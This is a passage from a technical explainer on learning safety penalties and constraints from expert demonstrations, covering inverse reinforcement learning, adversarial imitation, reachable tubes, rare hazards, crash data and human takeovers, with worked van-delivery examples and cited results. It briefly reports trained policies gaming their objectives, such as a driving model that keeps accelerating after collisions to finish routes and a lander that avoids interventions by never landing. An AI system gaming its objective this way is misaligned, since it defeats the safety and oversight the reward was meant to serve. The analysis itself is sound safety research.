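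If the experts demonstrate only one task, this game can end with a constraint that forbids everything they did not do. Reinforcement learning algorithms often reward a policy for some randomness, so the policy occasionally tries every street. The constraint player then gains by penalizing every street the experts did not use.

The remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same constraint. Suppose drivers also use the canal road to reach other customers who live beside the canal. A constraint that penalized the canal road would then penalize the experts too, so the algorithm drops it. If drivers on many different jobs still go around the square, that is stronger evidence that the constraint should penalize the square.

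Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with ten start-and-goal combinations. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside one. They drew the learned constraints on a grid of 100 cells, 36 wall and 64 open. The constraint learned from one task correctly marked all the walls but also marked 15 open cells as wall, including seven of the ten goal positions. Averaging ten separately learned constraints gave 16 false walls, and marking a cell as wall if any of the ten did gave 33. A single constraint learned from the pooled data matched the true maze in every cell.

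The separately fitted constraints had used the same ten sets of demonstrations, so the gain came from fitting all the tasks together. But the maze was a favourable test, because the ten tasks covered most of it, the reward for each was known exactly, and the demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint. Kim and colleagues' general guarantee of exact recovery requires as many sufficiently different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 400 for a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. They also prove a weaker guarantee that requires far fewer policies and covers average safety and reward on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

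Varied tasks do not help if the constraint has the wrong form. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as staying out of blue areas until the robot has reached a green one. It searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and earlier policies break. With one exception, the methods it was compared against, including Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs in new environments. This was a hard test for most of them because a cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot express "until". *ILCL* also broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on one insertion task, though usually by a small margin.

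Collecting varied demonstrations also takes a lot of work. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and selects new ones for the information they would add. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses counterfactual constraint learning, which also tries to learn more from safe data alone.

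### Penalty or hard constraint

On the original delivery, a penalty of 2.5 for crossing the square is enough to make the van take the ring road, because it lowers the square's return to −4.5. If an urgent parcel makes the quick route across the square worth 3 units more, the return after the penalty rises to −1.5 and the van drives across, whereas a ban would still have kept it out.

A penalty can fail when the task reward grows, but a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken penalty when the alternatives disappear. If the algorithm has forbidden both the square and the canal road, and roadworks close the ring road, the van cannot deliver at all. With only a modest penalty on the canal road, the van would take that road and arrive late.

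This choice matters less during fitting than it might seem. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in Kim and colleagues' game the price λ and the cost c appear only as a product. Suppose the algorithm may choose any positive multiple of each cost function. It can then learn λc directly as a single function, and the separate search for λ is redundant. The problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward and an unknown penalty:

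max over c, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

The comparison used five simulated robots that had to stay within limits, mostly on their horizontal position. The constraint learner was a version of Anwar and colleagues' method. Even the basic form of the simpler method broke the limits less often on nearly every summary measure and earned about as much reward before the first violation. An improved form earned significantly more reward on all four summary measures and had significantly fewer violations on three. Of the changes, adding a term that keeps the learned cost near zero on the experts' states helped most.

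Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while the constraint learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from the excavator study, so the two formulations were not compared cleanly. When they rebuilt the constraint learner with SAC, it performed worse than the published PPO version. Results also varied a lot between training runs, and Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler method is better in every case. Still, these tests did not justify the extra layer of optimisation, and using it now requires evidence that it helps.

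The designer can still use the learned cost as a constraint afterwards. For the urgent parcel, the designer would keep the fitted cost of 2.5 for the square and let the multiplier rise again. Once the multiplier passed 2, the van would return to the ring road. The designer therefore gets the shape of the cost from the demonstrations but has to set its scale again for each new task.

### Constraint learners against an unconstrained policy

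Anwar and colleagues score whole runs, so the log-probability of a run is, up to a constant, its return plus the sum of log ζ over its steps, where ζ is the network's probability that a step is allowed. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, raise two objections to this. One is that the score can be too strict, because the probabilities multiply across steps. If the network gives each of 200 steps a 0.99 chance of being allowed, the whole run gets only 0.13.

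The score can also be too lenient where the task reward is high. A score of 0.5, which gives no indication of whether a step is safe, lowers the log-probability by just 0.69. If crossing the square involves one such step and its return before this penalty is 2 units higher than the ring road's, the model still predicts that drivers will cross the square 3.7 times as often as they take the ring road. Anwar and colleagues' separate limit on cost should eventually exclude such a route, if the multiplier has time to rise, but a method that only adds log ζ to the reward has no such limit.

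Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, does not infer a constraint. It estimates the long-run value of each action, and in states unlike the demonstrations it caps that value using a demonstrated state for comparison. It also replaces some of the task reward there with a penalty based on a classifier's output. They tested it on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, with 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded using a keyboard. These are the results for a task in which a simple robot steers to a goal past hazards:

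| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | "Pessimistic" cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeQIL (SAC) | 5.27 | 34.22 | 36.93 |
| Adversarial imitation (SAC) | 7.17 | 44.80 | 63.40 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method, setting 2 (PPO) | 23.21 | 62.60 | 72.47 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method, setting 7 (PPO) | −0.50 | 42.80 | 78.23 |
| Variational constraint learner (PPO) | 21.87 | 62.97 | 73.78 |
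| No constraint (SAC) | 27.47 | 49.15 | 51.36 |
| No constraint (PPO, two settings) | 23.64 and 26.70 | 60.99 and 57.17 | 68.98 and 58.85 |

The variational learner estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. Both this learner and setting 2 of Anwar and colleagues' method had a higher mean cost than the reference, an unconstrained SAC policy. All three constraint learners did worse than the reference on the pessimistic score, which is the mean plus one standard deviation over three training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe this score as a worst case, but a single training run can easily turn out worse.

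The constraint learners used PPO, so SAC is also the wrong baseline for them. Unconstrained PPO had a mean cost of 57 to 61, so two of the three learners did about as badly as a policy with no constraint. Setting 7 had a lower mean cost, but its standard deviation was 35 and it earned no reward. Most likely, these methods learned little of use on this task but did not make the robot more dangerous.

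Compared with unconstrained SAC, which is a fair baseline, SafeQIL reduced the mean cost by 30% and the reward by 81%. The human demonstrator earned twice SafeQIL's reward with zero cost, so every method was far from matching the demonstrator it learned from. Removing SafeQIL's cap on values lowered the mean cost from 34 to 29 but increased the spread from 3 to 14, which suggests that the cap mainly makes training more consistent. Removing the penalty in unfamiliar states raised the mean cost to 45.

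The ranking changed on other tasks. Where the robot only had to stay inside a boundary, the variational constraint learner had a mean cost of 5.49, compared with 29.28 for SafeQIL and at least 250 for the unconstrained policies. It earned about the same reward as SafeQIL. On two harder tasks with a simulated car, its costs were low largely because it failed to do the tasks.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with up to eight times as many demonstrations, most methods performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, so the demonstrations contained conflicting actions for similar situations, but they did not test this.

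### Choosing between the families

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning suits problems where people can name the relevant features and a planner can solve the task quickly. Its weights are easy to inspect, and it accounts for how attractive each avoided option was. A designer can see that the evidence for penalizing the square is that drivers gave up a lot to avoid it, whereas they gave up only a little to avoid the canal road.

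Adversarial methods are the better choice when nobody can list the features or write down the task reward, and simulation takes little compute. They are a reasonable way to get a policy that behaves like the experts, but a worse way to get a penalty that someone wants to inspect or reuse, as the van example shows.

Inverse constraint learning makes the best use of a known task reward, and it is the natural choice when the same safety requirement must hold across many tasks. The maze results suggest collecting demonstrations of different tasks before collecting more of the same one. Hugessen and colleagues' results suggest fitting the cost as a plain penalty first, and adding a separate multiplier during fitting only if that fails. Either version should be compared with an unconstrained policy trained with the same algorithm. Without that comparison, two of the constraint learners on the hazard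 task would have appeared to make the robot more dangerous, when they probably just had little effect.

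## What the fitted penalty measures

Most of the fitting methods above raise the penalty where the policy goes and the experts do not, so the penalty they produce measures difference from the experts. It tracks danger only when the experts stayed away because of danger.

### The best possible classifier

Adversarial training shows this most clearly, because the best classifier has a simple formula. Take one state that makes up a share A of the experts' time and a share B of the policy's. If the classifier outputs D there, the state adds

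−A log D − B log(1 − D)

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives A/D = B/(1 − D), so the best output is

D* = A / (A + B)

which is the expert density divided by the sum of the two densities. The corresponding penalty is the log-ratio

c = log[(1 − D*) / D*] = log(B / A)

The fitted penalty for a state is the logarithm of how many times more often the policy visits that state than the experts do, and it includes no measure of harm.

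The penalty for touching a kerb also changes as the policy changes, although the damage to the tyre stays the same. Suppose the experts touch a kerb in 0.01% of time steps. When the policy touches one in 10% of steps, the penalty for a touch is log 1,000, or 6.9. At 1% it is 4.6, and at 0.01% it is zero. If the policy then touches kerbs a tenth as often as the experts, the penalty is −2.3, so training rewards it for touching them. Using −log D instead keeps the penalty positive, but once the policy matches the experts, the penalty is 0.69 everywhere they go, whether on the kerb or on the open road.

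Real classifiers are less stable than the formula suggests. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports experiments in which the rewards were unstable even when the policy was paused and only the classifier kept training. The paper also warns that if the classifier separates the two sets of data perfectly, the reward log D becomes log 0.

In states that neither the experts nor the policy visit, A and B are both zero, so every output gives the same loss. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of training, notes in its proof that the best classifier need not be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number, which depends on its starting weights and on how it extrapolates from other states. If a flooded underpass and a dry one produce similar inputs to the network, they will probably get similar penalties.

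### Common, rare and never visited

Suppose the van's new route passes a hospital, so it pulls onto the verge for ambulances 100 times as often as the experts did. Early in training, it also sometimes enters a flooded underpass. Three common ways to compare a policy with experts give these results:

| State | Experts' share of time | Policy's share of time | Log density ratio | Contribution to KL, policy to experts | Inside the experts' visited region? |
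|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, normal speed | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Pulled over for an ambulance | 0.01% | 1% | 4.6 | 0.046 | Yes, if recorded |
| Flooded underpass, early in training | 0 | 0.1% | Infinite | Infinite | No |
| Flooded underpass, once the policy avoids it | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No |

The density ratio penalises the van for giving way to ambulances. The KL divergence weights each ratio by the share of time the policy spends on that behaviour, so this rare manoeuvre adds little to the total. Both measures give a clear signal about the underpass only while the policy still drives into it.

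Whether a state counts as visited depends on which time steps were sampled, though not on the policy. With 5,000 recorded time steps, treated as independent, there is a 61% chance that none shows a van pulled over for an ambulance. If none does, the verge and the underpass get the same label.

A safety filter leaves another controller alone until its next action would leave the safe region, then substitutes the closest safe action. Yang and Sibai (2025) compared ways of labelling states for such a filter in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. One earlier method, ROCBF, treats the edge of the experts' visited region as unsafe. Its filter was too strict for a simulated robot that could stop instantly. It prevented all collisions, but the robot reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs. The filter was far too lax for a simulated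 car that moved at a fixed speed and could only steer, and 69.3% of those runs ended in a collision.

Yang and Sibai's own method also uses a reference controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety, and looks for states that this controller would have entered but the experts did not. With this method, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 80.6% of its runs, and the car collided in 1.8% of its runs. Even so, the constraint learned for the robot covered open ground far from the obstacle, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle.

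### Learning where an accident becomes unavoidable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with ideal data, constraint learning recovers the *backward reachable tube*. The tube includes the *failure set*, the states in which the accident has already happened, and any states from which the accident can no longer be avoided, so it is usually larger than the failure set.

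They begin with a lemma that the best policies are identical for two experts with the same goals, one who must stay out of the failure set and one who must stay out of the tube. An expert who never has an accident cannot have entered the tube, because an accident would have followed. Staying out of the tube also keeps an expert out of the failure set, since the tube contains it. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which set the expert was trying to avoid.

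The lemma assumes that the expert is safe against the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice, because Qadri and colleagues define the tube by that worst case. A real driver can enter the tube and still avoid failure if the worst disturbance doesn't happen. Demonstrations from such drivers would make the learned region too small.

Their main theorem says that a single round of idealised constraint learning recovers exactly the tube. The proof uses the density ratio:

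1. The first policy trains with no constraint and earns a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state at least occasionally.
2. The experts maximise the same reward, including the bonus, while avoiding accidents. They visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally, and never enter the tube.
3. The best classifier gives each state the penalty log(policy density / expert density). This is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

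Under these assumptions, the ambulance problem disappears because pulling over gets a finite penalty and only the unavoidable accidents get an infinite one. But real drivers do not visit every safe street at random. Qadri and colleagues suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks so that together the experts cover the safe states. Any safe states they still miss also get an infinite penalty.

Later rounds of fitting are harder to interpret because a policy that satisfies the first constraint no longer enters the tube, so the ratio inside the tube is undefined. Kim and colleagues' game avoids this problem by keeping the earlier policies in the comparison.

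Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Both had a basic forward speed of 0.6. The agile version could change its speed and its rate of turn by up to 1.5, and the sluggish version by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or 0.85 diagonally. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, just fast enough to resist the strongest push. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance could carry it into the obstacle if it came too close.

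Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' method for five rounds. They then computed the true tubes with a standard solver, on a grid with 200 points along each of the three dimensions. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was also larger. The learned regions resembled the true tubes but did not match them exactly. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in coverage, which arise because each extra task requires training another policy. They also report classification scores averaged over three training runs, but according to the caption those scores are a comparison with the failure set, so the evidence for the tube itself is mainly visual.

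The experiment may also explain why earlier studies seemed to recover the obstacle itself. Many of those studies used agile systems, whose tube is almost the same as the failure set. For Yang and Sibai's robot, which can stop instantly, the two are identical.

### From a dry road to a wet one

A driver who sees an obstacle ahead can stop in time only if it is further away than the braking distance v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a van that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. On a wet road where it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m, so the edge of the tube at that speed is 25 m further from the obstacle, even though the obstacle is in the same place.

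If a safety filter keeps using the boundary learned on the dry road, it starts braking at half the distance the wet road requires. The van then hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h.

Retraining the policy can fix this. Suppose designers train it in a wet-road simulator and require it to stay out of the dry-road tube. A van travelling at 20 m/s is outside that tube when it is 40 m from the obstacle, but it can no longer brake hard enough to stay outside. To obey the constraint, the policy must start braking by 50 m, which is the correct distance. Qadri and colleagues predict some excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a less agile one, such as the van on a wet road. Their lemma implies there is none, because a policy that never crashes on the wet road stays out of the wet-road tube, which contains the dry-road tube.

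A constraint learned on a wet road makes the van too cautious on a dry one. The van has to leave 50 m of space when 25 m would be enough, and in dense traffic there may be no permitted way to make the delivery.

When the dynamics stay the same, the tube helps. A penalty on collisions alone applies only at the moment of impact, so the learner must still discover which earlier decisions made the collision unavoidable, information the tube already contains. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which estimates the long-run return from each state and makes good actions easier to find but, like the tube, depends on the dynamics. A filter also needs the tube, because it must intervene while the van can still stop.

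In practice, the learned tube may be too inaccurate to rely on. Yang and Sibai also tested their filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to avoid the ground. The quadrotor crashed in 17.1% of runs with their filter, compared with 1.5% with a filter trained on the same kind of data with correct safety labels. Performance depended heavily on the threshold for counting a state as unsafe, which they set separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6. They recommend choosing the threshold by testing on validation data, but that requires knowing which runs were unsafe, and learning from demonstrations was supposed to remove the need for that information.

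### Many penalties fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of expert behavior does not uniquely determine the penalty. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best if all runs have the same length. It can change which policy is best when runs end on arrival, as they did in the excavator study.

A less obvious change, called potential shaping, can move a cost from one place to another:

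r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

Here η is any function of the state, and E[η(s′)] is its expected value in the next state. Over a whole run, each step adds back, on average, what the previous step subtracted, so only the starting value of η remains, which is the same for every policy. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically, as long as the dynamics do not change.

Suppose the van is approaching a junction with cross traffic. Driving straight on saves the most time and gives a reward of 2, braking late gives 1, and braking early gives 0. Being in the junction carries a penalty of 10. On a dry road, braking late always stops the van at the line, but on a wet road the van slides into the junction half the time. Let η be 10 in the junction and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The shaped version removes the penalty for being in the junction and applies the same penalty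 of 10 to choosing to drive into it.

| | True penalty | Shaped penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being in the junction | 10 | 0 |
| Extra cost of choosing to drive on | 0 | 10 |
| Return from driving on | −8 | −8 |
| Return from braking early | 0 | 0 |
| Return from braking late, dry road | 1 | 1 |
| Return from braking late, wet road | −4 | 1 |

The true and shaped penalties agree completely on the dry road. On the wet road, early braking is better under the true penalty, but late braking is better under the shaped one because it does not penalize sliding into the junction by accident.

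More dry-road demonstrations could never show which penalty is right. Adding tasks on the same road would improve coverage but leave the ambiguity, because the shaping terms cancel for any task reward. Demonstrations on a wet road would resolve it, because drivers who care about being in the junction would brake early.

### What can narrow the choice

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite problem, in which the safety constraints are known and the task reward is not. Its results on potential shaping are still relevant because demonstrations reveal only the combined effect of task reward and penalty. The ambiguity that potential shaping creates in the reward can therefore also appear in the penalty.

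They prove that, under their assumptions, the fitted reward is guaranteed to transfer to small changes in the dynamics and to any choice of safety limits only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. The data never do this when the reward can be any function of state and action.

A safety limit that constrains the expert's behavior makes the reward even harder to recover. In one example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, plus a bonus for randomness. Without a limit, the expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety limit caps this at 75%. The expert would behave the same way if the better action had a reward of 5. Fitting a reward without accounting for the limit gives a difference of 1.1 between the actions instead of 2. If the limit is later lifted, an agent optimizing the fitted reward with the same bonus still takes the better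 action only 75% of the time.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition, which designers can check, no combination of the allowed features may reproduce a shaping term, a safety cost or a mixture of the two. They tested it in a simulated grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, using the expert's exact behaviour instead of a sample. One version allowed rewards only in the 20 edge cells, where the true rewards were, and met the condition. The other allowed rewards in any cell and failed the condition. The table shows how much return the resulting policies lost compared with the expert's optimum.

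| How the reward was fitted | Loss with original limits | Loss with limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cells only, limits included | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| All cells, limits included | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Edge cells only, limits ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All cells, limits ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Among the rewards fitted without the limits, the flexible one did ten times better in the original setting but twice as badly in the new one. It was flexible enough to reproduce the effect of the limits, and it still reproduced that effect after the limits were gone. A good fit to the demonstrations therefore did not indicate how well the reward would transfer.

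Checking the condition requires knowing both the dynamics and the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that learning from several experts with different dynamics and constraints might reduce that need, but leave this to future work.

Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning a constraint under each set of dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would remove from the constraint any states that are dangerous for one vehicle but not another. How close the result comes to the failure set depends on which vehicles are included. In the braking example, the dry-road tube lies inside the wet-road one, so combining them gives the dry-road tube, which is still 25 m deep at 20 m/s. A vehicle that brakes poorly but swerves well would add more information. Qadri and colleagues also raise the option of learning the constraint from features that do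 not depend on the dynamics, as inverse reinforcement learning often does.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

If no further data are available, a designer still has to choose among the rewards that fit the existing data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using their average, or centroid. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest average return across the set. The set has no natural limits, so it has to be bounded before the average is taken. The usual choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies before any data arrive, so the paper uses a different boundary that gives every policy equal weight.

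If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for that action and 0 for any other. If the expert's choices are partly random in the way the maximum-entropy model describes, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

Neither formula contains any evidence about states the experts never visited, so the algorithms assign them default values. For the first kind of expert, every action in an unvisited state gets 1/n, where n is the number of actions. With five actions, a step through the flooded underpass earns 0.2, more than the 0 for an unusual turn on a familiar street. For the second kind, unvisited states get the lowest value the algorithm allows, which is −4.6 if the minimum probability is 1%. The assumption about how experts choose therefore determines whether the underpass looks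 mildly attractive or as bad as possible.

Lazzati and Metelli ran small simulations on a 10-by-10 grid in which the direction controls were reversed in the new environment. The policies still mostly repeated the experts' actions in the states the experts had visited. That may be a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but a van on a wet road could end up braking as if the road were dry. The method also works only for problems small enough to list every state.

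Averaging can also weaken a serious penalty. Averaging just the true and shaped penalties from the junction, with equal weight, reduces the penalty for being in the junction from 10 to 5. If late braking slides the van into the junction half the time, its expected return under the averaged penalty is −1.5, and the van correctly brakes early. But if the chance of sliding is 15%, the expected return is +0.25 under the averaged penalty and −0.5 under the true one, so the van wrongly brakes late. It should brake early whenever the chance exceeds 10%, but with the averaged penalty it does so only above 20%.

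Lazzati and Metelli also discuss a more conservative rule, which minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best policy, but in this example it gives the same 20% threshold. Judging each action by its lowest return under either penalty would restore the 10% threshold, but the van would then sometimes brake early for no benefit if the shaped penalty were correct.

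## Rare hazards that the experts never showed

Skilled operators avoid danger, so their records lack both accidents and recoveries. A good driver slows down before a blind corner, so the record contains neither the collision nor the emergency swerve that might have prevented it. A policy trained on that record may have no penalty for the danger and no example of how to escape it.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving model trained only on successful driving. In the CARLA simulator, the model often kept accelerating after a collision and hit other things as well. This sometimes improved its score, because the car left the scene and finished its route.

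### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a certain bridge on the van's routes ices over without warning, and a driver meets the ice once in 10,000 hours on average. If such events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that T hours of driving contain none is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

For 500 hours this is e^(−0.05), or 95.1%, so a 500-hour dataset has only a 4.9% chance of containing the ice.

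The same formula shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Setting the probability of no events to 5% gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/T, the chance of at least one event in T hours would be more than 95%. So after T hours with no event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/T, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 500 hours, the bound is one event in 167 hours, which is 60 times the true rate in this example.

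| Hours recorded | Chance of containing the hazard | 95% bound on the rate if it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 1 in 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 hours |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 hours |

Even 30,000 hours of demonstrations would probably contain only a handful of examples of the hazard, too few to fit a penalty to. Yet an operator with a thousand vans, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it about once a day.

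Real records are usually weaker evidence than the table suggests, because hours of driving are not independent. A record made entirely in July contains no ice, whether it is 500 hours long or 30,000. The bound also covers only the experts' driving, not the policy's. If the experts kept a three-second gap to the vehicle in front, sudden braking ahead seldom put them in danger. It will endanger a policy that keeps a one-second gap far more often, and the experts' clean record can't be used to bound that risk.

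### Why a hazard is absent from the record

Recording more driving helps only if the drivers had not met the hazard yet, and the new recordings must cover the conditions in which it occurs, such as winter mornings.

Sometimes a hazard occurs but the log doesn't record it. If a van's log contains only position and speed, a child running into the road appears as unexplained hard braking. Human takeovers can also hide failures. For example, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that misses a mug, then completes the task after an operator corrects its movement. Unless the log marks who was in control, the run looks like a success. The remedy is to log more, including the state that triggered each takeover and the operator's reason for it.

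Drivers may also avoid a hazard so early that the avoidance looks like style. Experienced drivers leave a metre of space beside parked cars in case a door opens. In 500 hours of driving, a door may never come close to hitting the van, so the log contains only examples of drivers keeping towards the middle of the road. An algorithm might treat this as a preference for a lane position and apply the resulting penalty equally on streets with no parked cars. Engineers could test for this by checking whether the habit disappears where no door could open, such as beside a railing, or by asking the drivers.

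### Learning from crashes

Crash records show what a penalty should cover, but a policy trained on them can also learn to copy the crashes. Many methods that train from a fixed dataset imitate the recorded actions and give more weight to the better ones. A common weight is exp(A), where the advantage A is how far the action's predicted return exceeds what is typical in that state. If an action that led to a crash has an advantage of −1, its weight is 0.37, so the policy still learns to imitate it a little.

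In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train the estimate of long-run return on both successful runs and crashes, so that states near a crash get low values, but the policy imitates only the successful runs. Their data came from a simulated robot crossing a cluttered room under the control of an already trained policy, with nine samples from successful runs for every one from a crash. They tested the learned policy in that room and two others.

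| Method | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful runs | 13.11% | 30.67% |
| Reinforcement learning, successful runs only | 12.33% | 27.40% |
| Reinforcement learning, crashes mixed in | 14.80% | 32.40% |
| Reinforcement learning, crashes affect values only | 10.89% | 25.33% |

Mixing in the crashes made the robot less safe than ignoring them. Using them only for the values gave the best result, but the gain over ignoring them was 1.4 percentage points, smaller than the reported spreads of 1.6 to 3.7 points in the overall rates. Some of the harm from mixing may have come from using too many crashes, since they presumably made up about 10% of each training batch when mixed in directly, compared with 1.5% of each batch for the values in the new method.

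A policy can also generate failures to train on. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simulated city in which pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while a robot decides what to do. Their expert was a planning program that could read pedestrians' velocities directly from the simulator. They trained a policy on 105 of the expert's runs, collected 120 runs from that policy, some of which failed, and trained a new policy on both sets. They ran each of the 16 test tasks twice, on unfamiliar maps.

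| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert (better of two versions) | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's runs | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's and own runs | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

The last policy collided 3.4 times less often per unit distance than the copying policy, but only part of this improvement came from the extra data. Switching from copying to reinforcement learning on the same expert runs cut the collision rate by a factor of 1.8, and adding the policy's own runs cut it by a further factor of 1.9. Those runs doubled the amount of data, though, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether another 120 expert runs would have helped as much.

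The most serious accidents were no rarer than under copying. The figures in the last column correspond to four, seven and four vehicle collisions in 32 runs. These counts are too small to show much either way, but a lower total can come entirely from fewer minor contacts.

In both studies the designers wrote the collision penalty by hand, and the policy learned from the failures which situations lead to a collision. To learn the penalty itself from failures, someone or something must first label them as bad. Collecting failures also requires crashes, so both groups did it in simulation.

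Near misses do less harm than crashes and are much more common. If a crash occurs once in 10,000 hours and there are 100 near misses for every crash, 500 hours will contain about five near misses. But someone has to define a near miss, for example as passing within half a second of a collision, and this reintroduces the hand-written threshold that learning was supposed to replace. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) learns to rank situations by risk, which is less demanding than putting a number on each one.

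### Learning from interventions

When a person supervises a policy and takes over if something looks wrong, the record covers the states that the policy reaches, which may never occur in the experts' own driving. The supervisor usually steps in before any damage occurs.

But takeovers are poor demonstrations. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities. Drivers often reacted late, and a model that copies these reactions learns to react late too. Some drivers took over when the car's plan was reasonable.

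To correct for this, Ren and colleagues generated alternatives to each recorded path. Some began the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, and others were variations on the car's own plans. A second network learned to score the paths. Training lowered the score of whatever the car had done in the six seconds before a takeover, relative to the alternatives. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it replaced that path as the training target, which happened for about a third of the targets in those six-second windows.

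The study tested the models in 587 reconstructed traffic scenes. The original model drove 70.87% of them successfully, the model that copied the takeovers 75.30%, and the model with corrected targets 81.60%. In the 245 scenes where cars cut in ahead, copying led to five more failures than no extra training. Most of the benefit appeared only when the earliest corrections were available. The success rate was 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.48% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. The study reports no variation across repeated training runs, and other traffic followed its recorded path regardless of what the car did. It leaves extremely rare cases to future work.

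In their log, navigation problems such as missing a turn accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, and obstacle avoidance for only 22.3%. A safety penalty applied to every takeover would therefore penalize a missed turn in the same way as a near collision.

Some methods penalise every takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a negative reward at the moment the human steps in. One advantage is that the human's correction does not have to be good. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that this penalty can fail when it is the only reward. Their supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the lander learned to avoid these stops by never approaching the ground.

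Their solution keeps the new policy π close to an earlier policy π₀ that already has some competence at the task. The reward at each step becomes

−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π ‖ π₀)

where φ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, and ω sets how strongly the old policy counts. If the task reward is known, adding it should also help, because the lander would then lose reward by staying in the air.

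Pronovost and colleagues also show that a policy which never triggers an intervention must avoid both the actions that trigger one directly and any action that leads to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. These states are a counterpart of the backward reachable tube, with the intervention in place of the accident. The resulting region will be larger than the true tube if supervisors step in early, and may be too small if they step in late.

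The main drawback is that somebody has to watch the whole time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reduces this burden by having the robot request help. Its method needed fewer interventions than two earlier methods of this kind. In its driving tests, however, the expert was itself a trained policy, and a situation counted as safety-critical if that expert braked or steered sharply. A robot that has never encountered ice may not request help on an icy bridge.

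The number of takeovers is also a poor measure of progress. *Physical AI* points out that takeovers can become less frequent while failures increase. A supervisor who has grown used to a reliable van may be watching it less closely.

### Reading an expert's caution

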